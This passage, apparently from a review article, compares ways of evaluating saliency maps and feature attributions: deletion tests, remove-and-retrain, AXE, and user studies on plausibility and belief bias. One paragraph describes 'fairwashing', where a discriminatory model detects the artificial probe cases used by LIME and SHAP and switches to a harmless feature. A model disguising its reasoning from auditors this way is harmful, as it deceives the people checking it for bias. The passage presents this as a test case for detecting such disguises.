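| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.54 |

Map A is better because its area is smaller. In the insertion test, which restores pixels to a blank or blurred image, a larger area is better.

A photograph with half its pixels painted grey is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's score may fall because it has lost evidence or because it handles grey patches badly. Researchers can also search directly for the order of pixel removal that makes the score fall fastest, and that order will do very well in the test without being a good description of how the model works.

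In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed "remove and retrain", or ROAR, to solve this problem. The tester greys out the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest in every image in the dataset, then trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network has learned from images with grey areas, any loss of accuracy should come from the missing information. Many popular attribution methods did no better in this test than removing pixels at random.

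### Leftover information

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues traced much of this result to the signs of the scores. Many methods give negative scores to pixels that count against the answer. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so the most negative pixels stay in the image until last. These pixels are often part of the object, so they can still be useful for recognising it.

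Suppose a network is undecided between two birds, a kite and a hawk, with a probability of 50% for each. It then sees a hooked beak, which adds 1 to its raw score for "kite" and 2 to its raw score for "hawk". The probability of "kite" becomes

e¹ / (e¹ + e²) ≈ 27%

The beak raised the raw score for "kite" but lowered its probability, so a correct map of that probability gives the beak a negative value. ROAR then leaves beaks in the pictures, and the new network can learn to recognise kites by them. If it does, its accuracy stays high, and the attribution method scores poorly on ROAR even though its map was correct.

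Cai and colleagues illustrate this with Integrated Gradients and the removal of 90% of the pixels. If the ranking is good, the new network's accuracy should be lower than after random removal, and it was 6% lower when they removed the pixels with the largest scores, regardless of sign.

Ignoring the signs doesn't solve the problem of redundant features. A model may use only one of two features that predict the answer equally well. A correct map gives all the credit to the feature the model uses, but if the tester removes that feature and retrains, the new network learns the other one and is just as accurate. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to retraining. They also note that deletion without retraining has a similar fault when the model accepts either feature, as the spam filter does.

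Cai and colleagues therefore reverse the procedure. They keep the highest-ranked pixels, remove the rest and measure how accurately a network can classify images from what remains. To save time and stay closer to the original model, they retrain only its final classifying layer, which they estimate is about 100 times faster than full retraining. They also run the version that removes the highest-ranked pixels, ignoring whether a pixel's score is positive or negative, and score each method by the area between the two accuracy curves. A random ranking should score about zero. The table shows the results for two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet50 and SwinT, a transformer.

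| Method | ResNet50 | SwinT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Gradient × input | 13.0 | 2.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Integrated Gradients with added noise | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Integrated Gradients did well on ResNet50 but was hardly better than random on SwinT, possibly because interactions between features cancel out. For example, suppose the function is f = (x₁ − x₂)², the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). On the straight line between the two points, x₁ always equals x₂, so the gradient is zero and both features get a score of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise moves the calculation off that line, which may be why the noisy version did much better.

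Cai and colleagues support the new test partly by noting that, in their smaller experiments, it ranked the methods as theory predicts, with Integrated Gradients first and plain gradients last. This argument still relies on expectations, though about attribution methods instead of images. Integrated Gradients may also have an advantage because the test replaces removed pixels with the same baseline that the method uses. The SwinT result is more reassuring because it went against the researchers' expectations.

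Retraining also means that the test scores a different model from the one the map is supposed to explain. In the X-ray example, the model relies on a hospital marker in 40 images out of 100, but the map always highlights the lungs. A new network trained on the lungs alone might diagnose those 40 patients correctly, and the map would then score well for highlighting evidence that the original model had not used. Retraining only the final layer reduces this problem, because the new layer can use only what the earlier layers already detect. The problem can remain, though, because the earlier layers may detect things that the original final layer ignored.

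### AXE

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose a test called AXE that needs no answer key, altered inputs or retraining of the model. They argue that a good explanation names the features that best predict the model's output. Their test covers data in tables, such as loan applications, and works as follows:

1. Take the n features that the explanation ranks highest for one case.
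2. Find the k other cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the case from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Repeat this for every case and report how often the prediction is right.

Suppose a model outputs yes whenever x₁ is positive and ignores x₂, and the data form four equal clusters around (2, 2), (2, −2), (−2, 2) and (−2, −2). For a case at (2, 2), an explanation based on x₁ leads to neighbours with x₁ near 2. The model outputs yes for all of them, so the explanation scores about 1. An explanation based on x₂ leads to neighbours from the clusters at (2, 2) and (−2, 2). The model outputs yes for half of them, so this explanation scores about 0.5.

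The researchers tested AXE on "fairwashing", in which someone disguises a discriminatory model. LIME and SHAP probe a model with artificial cases, and the attack exploits this. The disguised model bases its decisions about real people on race or gender but switches to a harmless feature when a case looks artificial, so the explanations name the harmless feature. In ten setups with data on credit and crime, AXE always scored the correct explanation above the false ones. Of two tests that alter features and measure the change in output, one made mistakes in three setups and the other in seven. These tests also probe the model with artificial cases, so the same disguise can work against them.

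*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) uses the fairwashing results from 2025 to apply the argument to groups of models that make similar predictions for different reasons. Comparing every model's explanation with one fixed answer, such as an expert's outline, rewards the same explanation for all of them and hides the differences that the explanations are supposed to reveal.

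A weakness of AXE is that a feature can predict a model's output even if the model doesn't use it. If postcode closely tracks race in the data, an explanation that names postcode will score almost as well as one that names race, even if the model uses only race. The false explanations in the fairwashing test were easier to catch because the features they named predicted the output much less well than race or gender did. It is also unclear how to extend AXE to photographs, where a picture's nearest neighbours, judged by a handful of pixels, are not very meaningful.

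The tests depend on different assumptions, so a method that passes several of them has better support than one that passes a single test many times.

| Test | What it assumes | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised weights or labels | A faithful map would look different for the scrambled network | Maps that hardly depend on what the network learned |
| Planted feature with reassigned labels | Results for planted features are a guide to natural ones | Maps that miss a feature the model must be using |
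| Captioned pictures | Accuracy without captions shows what the network uses when they are present | Maps that give readers the wrong impression |
| Trojan patch | The patch alone triggers the wrong answer | Maps with much of their weight off the patch |
| FunnyBirds correctness score | The network handles each part of the bird separately | Maps that rank the parts in the wrong order |
| Deletion and insertion | The model responds normally to damaged images | Rankings that don't match the effect of removing pixels |
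| Remove and retrain | The map has found all the useful information, including any the model ignored | Maps that leave useful information behind |
| Keep and retrain | The new network uses what the original used | Maps that select uninformative pixels |
| AXE | Features that predict the model's output are the ones it uses | Explanations that name poor predictors, including some deliberate disguises |

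## Whether expected explanations help the people who read them

A defender of the comparison with experts could concede that it doesn't measure faithfulness but argue that it is still useful, because explanations are meant for people. A doctor can't use a faithful map that they don't understand, so perhaps researchers should reward maps that look the way doctors expect.

Whether this defence works depends on what counts as helping. People may like an explanation, trust the model more because of it, or make better decisions with it, and any one of these can happen without the others.

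### Coherence as a practical standard

Jacovi and Goldberg had argued that human labels can't test faithfulness. Jacovi later helped develop a standard that judges explanations by their effect on the reader. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) point out that an explanation leaves its reader with a mental model, a set of beliefs about why the system did what it did. They call the explanation successful if this mental model is coherent, meaning that nothing the reader later sees the system do contradicts it.

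Jacovi and colleagues don't include faithfulness in their definition. They regard it as useful but not necessary, because nobody can prove it for a neural network and people accept each other's explanations without such proof. People look for contradictions, and if a reasonable search finds none, they treat the explanation as correct enough. If they find one, they can ask more questions and revise their beliefs.

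This is a sensible standard for everyday use, but it gives little support to scoring maps against experts' marks. It measures whether what the reader believes after seeing an explanation matches what the model does next, whereas coherence in the Co-12 scheme is agreement with what the reader believed beforehand. With the wolf classifier, a map highlighting the snow contradicts what most people know about wolves, but someone who accepts it will correctly predict that the model will label a husky on snow "wolf". A map highlighting the animal's face looks much more reasonable, but anyone who believes it will predict the wrong label for that husky.

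A map can also point to the right place and still mislead. Suppose a model rates the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the map highlights "Mexican". The reader can't tell whether the model treats the word as a nationality or as a kind of food, so they don't know whether changing it to "Indian" or to "fish" would matter. Jacovi and colleagues warn that readers fill such gaps with their own assumptions, partly because people tend to understand machines by analogy with themselves. Readers are probably less likely to notice they are doing this when the map looks the way they expect.

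The standard's reliability depends on how thoroughly people search for contradictions. If a map always highlights the lungs but the model relies on a printed marker, a radiologist who sees only X-rays with the marker may never come across a case that exposes the mistake. Jacovi and colleagues leave it to society or regulators to decide how long the search should last.

### The case against aiming for plausibility

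Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem*, argue that plausibility is the wrong target even for explanations made for people. It is a position paper with no new experiments, but it draws on their earlier study of neurosurgeons who used heat maps from a model that grades brain tumours. The surgeons preferred maps that missed part of the relevant evidence to maps that highlighted areas outside it, because those areas confused them.

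Jin and colleagues think the confusion arises because a heat map leaves out most of the reasoning. It shows a region and a predicted grade, and the surgeon infers that the region shows tumour enhancement, which indicates a high grade. When the region lies outside the tumour, the surgeon can't fill in the missing steps. Moving the region back onto the tumour would hide this problem without solving it. A better explanation would describe what the model had detected there. They compare the model to an alien that should learn to speak in human grammar but needn't say what a human would have said.

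A numerical example illustrates their argument about trust. Suppose a model is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a doctor accepts its answer whenever the map looks sensible. The maps look sensible in 76 of the 80 right cases and in 5 of the 20 wrong ones. The doctor correctly accepts 76 answers and rejects 15, for a total of 91 correct decisions. A developer then changes the maps so that all 100 look sensible. The doctor now accepts every answer and makes 80 correct decisions, no better than the model alone, although the share of sensible-looking maps has risen from 81% to 100%.

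Jin and colleagues would therefore reward a method when its maps are plausible for right answers and implausible for wrong ones. They would still compare maps with human annotations, but only as an easier substitute for readers' judgement before a study with real users. They also require faithfulness separately, because Jacovi and Goldberg's invented system, which highlights punctuation when the answer is wrong, would otherwise get a perfect score.

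A faithful map may not reveal an error either, because a model can use the right part of the input and still get the answer wrong. Experiments are needed to measure how often maps help people catch errors.

### Overlap scores and people's decisions

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 people without special training to decide whether an image classifier had labelled pictures correctly. Each participant saw the picture, the label and the classifier's confidence. Most also saw one kind of explanation. Some saw heat maps from Grad-CAM or extremal perturbation, the mask method of Fong and colleagues. Others saw maps from a salient-object detector, which highlights the main object and has no access to the classifier. The rest of this group saw the three most similar training pictures with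 the predicted label.

The researchers chose the pictures so that the classifier was wrong about two-thirds of them. An adversarial attack caused half of those errors. The table gives the average share of correct decisions.

| Explanation shown | Everyday categories | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
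| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The heat maps made almost no difference on everyday categories, and extremal perturbation made people significantly worse at judging dog breeds. The results looked better when Nguyen and colleagues left out the attacked pictures and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. On everyday categories, people with any of the three heat maps then beat the classifier alone by 6 to 8 percentage points, compared with 4 points for people who saw only its confidence. But the salient-object map, which contains no information about the classifier, gave a similar benefit. It may have helped only by drawing people's eyes to the object.

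Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether maps with better overlap scores led to better decisions. For Grad-CAM on everyday categories, accuracy had a correlation of 0.21 with the pointing game, 0.22 with IoU and 0.15 with a box test. In every other combination of method and dataset, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

These figures are good evidence against using overlap to measure usefulness, but they have two limits. Only a few people saw each picture with a given explanation, so the accuracy for each picture was noisy, which would weaken any correlation. The researchers also had to leave out the pictures that the classifier got wrong, because the annotators' boxes mark the true category rather than the predicted one. The figures therefore can't show whether overlap helps people catch the classifier's mistakes, the task a doctor would most need help with.

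Colin and colleagues measured whether explanations teach people to predict a model, which is closer to Jacovi's coherence. They recruited 1,150 participants and analysed the results of about 720 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's answers and explanation maps, then predicted its answers to seven new pictures. The new pictures had no maps that could give the answers away.

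The researchers used three tasks. In one, a classifier told wolves from huskies by the background. In another, a classifier separated two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. In the third, a classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanations.

| Map shown during training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
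|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| A map made without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM helped most on the wolf task. By the third round, people who had trained with it correctly predicted the classifier's output 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people without explanations. The Grad-CAM group had learned from the maps to watch the background, but those maps would have scored poorly on an overlap test.

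Faithfulness scores didn't predict usefulness either. Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness with the deletion test and found no clear relationship, or perhaps a slightly negative one. A good deletion score therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will learn from the map. But the study compared only six methods, and deletion is a doubtful measure of faithfulness, so the result doesn't show that people can do without faithful maps.

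No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that this is because a saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but not which features it detected there. For example, knowing that the model relies on the ears doesn't reveal which ear shape it associates with which species. Consistent with this, maps were less useful when the regions they highlighted looked similar in the two classes, though the three tasks also differed in other ways. An expert's outline also shows only location, so making maps match outlines more closely wouldn't solve the problem.

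Users can also trust explanations equally but learn different amounts about the model from them. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, an April 2025 user study by Kares, Speith and colleagues, compared LIME, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. Users' trust and satisfaction didn't differ between the three methods, but Grad-CAM improved their understanding of the model the most. Guided backpropagation scored best on automatic metrics.

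### Following a model that matches one's intuition

People respond to explanations that fit their expectations. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) showed participants the age and education of invented people, a prediction of whether each one earned more than $50,000, and the feature that supposedly mattered most to the prediction. The researchers wrote the predictions and explanations themselves instead of using a real model, so they could change an explanation without changing the prediction.

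The main comparison used 70 participants who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. One prediction was that a young person with a master's degree had a high income. Participants agreed with such predictions 90.7% of the time when the explanation was education and 83.6% of the time when it was age. Because the predictions were the same, the explanation alone accounts for the difference of about seven points.

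Agreement dropped to 22–25% in other conditions, but the predictions there had changed to ones that participants would probably have rejected anyway. Chen and colleagues warn against attributing those larger gaps to the explanation.

A separate group saw the same profiles with the features renamed "A" and "B". They agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for everyone who saw the real names. People who have no intuition about a task seem to defer to the model. Both results are about trust, meaning whether people followed the model's advice. The study didn't measure whether following it was a good decision.

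### Belief bias

People judge arguments partly by whether they already believe the conclusion, rather than by the logic alone, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. If all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. The logic is valid, but people are more likely to reject this argument than the same one about cats. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, note that time pressure makes this bias worse, which is a concern when researchers rely on crowd workers who earn more by working faster.

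Belief bias can spoil a test of explanations. An accurate model usually gives the answer people would give themselves, so participants can predict its answer without learning anything from the explanation. González and colleagues therefore tested two models that answer questions about a passage. One was an ordinary, fairly accurate model. They trained the other to pick out the first place where the question's last word appears in the passage, a rule no reader would expect. The table shows how often participants predicted each model's answer.

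| Words highlighted by | Ordinary model | Model with the odd rule |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45% | 16% |
| Integrated Gradients | 84% | 58% |
| Plain gradients | 79% | 69% |

Without explanations, participants gave the true answer 48% of the time for the odd model, three times as often as they gave the model's answer. Both kinds of highlighting helped a great deal. But Integrated Gradients helped more on the ordinary model and plain gradients helped more on the odd one, so a researcher who tested only the ordinary model would have picked the method that is worse at revealing surprising behavior.

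Something similar happened when participants used the highlighted words to choose the better of two models. With Integrated Gradients, they chose the ordinary model over the odd one 95% of the time, but did little better than guessing (52%) when the alternative was a moderately good model. With plain gradients, they scored 89% and 85%. The large difference between the methods was not visible in the easy comparison between a sensible model and an absurd one.

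### How HIVE limits prior belief

Kim, Meister and colleagues use the related term "confirmation bias" in *HIVE*, a set of tasks for testing visual explanations on people. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. In the agreement task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they believed 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

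Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations encourage trust even when the model is wrong. Participants clearly did trust the model when it was wrong, but no group did the task without explanations, so the results can't show how much of that trust came from the maps.

Their main task, the distinction task, makes it harder to rely on prior belief. Participants see four predictions for one picture, each with its explanation, and choose the one they think is right. They have to compare explanations rather than accept a single map because it looks reasonable. The researchers also hide the names of the predicted categories and use bird species that few participants would know. With Grad-CAM, participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model's own prediction was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. Guessing would have given 25%.

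Overlap scores, which measure how well the Grad-CAM maps located the object, had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the agreement task and no meaningful relationship with their choices in the distinction task. Participants still wanted explanations. On average, they said they would switch to a model without them only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, or 10.9 points for high-risk ones. They tended to believe predictions that came with explanations, but could rarely use the explanations to find the right answer when the model was wrong.

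Hiding the names, however, may lead HIVE to underestimate how well an ornithologist could use the same maps. Chen and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that an explanation derived only from the model can't help people spot the model's errors unless they bring some knowledge of the task. They imagine an alien who knows no human language and sees that a model sorted an article into "sports" because of the word "basketball". The alien learns something about the model but can't tell whether the model is right. Participants looking at unnamed bird species are in a similar position.

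Readers' expectations are therefore useful for checking the model rather than the explanation. A doctor who sees a map highlight a metal token can use medical knowledge to reject the diagnosis, as long as nobody has adjusted the map to look medical. Even then, the doctor may be wrong to object. Chen and colleagues describe a model that uses the word "Chicago" to detect fake hotel reviews. The word is informative because the hotels were in Chicago and people who invent reviews tend to leave out specific details, but its use seems absurd to a reader who doesn't know this.

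### Predicting which explanations people like

Studies with people are slow, so some researchers want to automate the evaluation. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues had 24 people give about 633,000 ratings of explanations on a five-point scale. The questions included whether the explanation was consistent with how the annotator would explain the predicted class, whether it could be trusted, and whether it was easy to understand. The researchers then trained a network, the PASTA-score, to predict the ratings for new explanations.

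The best version's predictions correlated at 0.50 with the annotators' most common rating on the first question, while a single annotator's ratings correlated at 0.84 with it. The score is therefore a rough guide to the preferences of 24 people. The annotators didn't have to catch a model's mistakes or predict its answers, so even their ratings of trust don't show whether that trust was deserved.

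Choosing explanations by preference does not have to make them less faithful. When Kazmierczak and colleagues used the score to pick the best-liked of several existing maps for each picture, a measure of faithfulness rose slightly, from 0.058 on average to 0.063. They then went further and changed how RISE builds its maps. RISE normally weights each random mask by the model's score for the masked picture. They mixed in the predicted rating:

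weight = λ × predicted human rating + (1 − λ) × model's score

With λ = 0 this is ordinary RISE, and with λ = 1 the weights depend only on what people are expected to like. The table shows the paper's two example pictures.

| λ | First picture: rating | First picture: faithfulness | Second picture: rating | Second picture: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.13 | 0.098 | 2.82 | 0.069 |
| 0.7 | 4.19 | 0.087 | 2.96 | 0.073 |
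| 1 | 4.32 | 0.033 | 3.15 | 0.067 |

On the first picture, the predicted rating rose by 0.19 points while faithfulness fell by two-thirds, and the map began to highlight areas that the original map had not. On the second, faithfulness hardly changed. Two pictures can only illustrate the risk, but Kazmierczak and colleagues caution that a method optimised only for preference would neglect what the model does.
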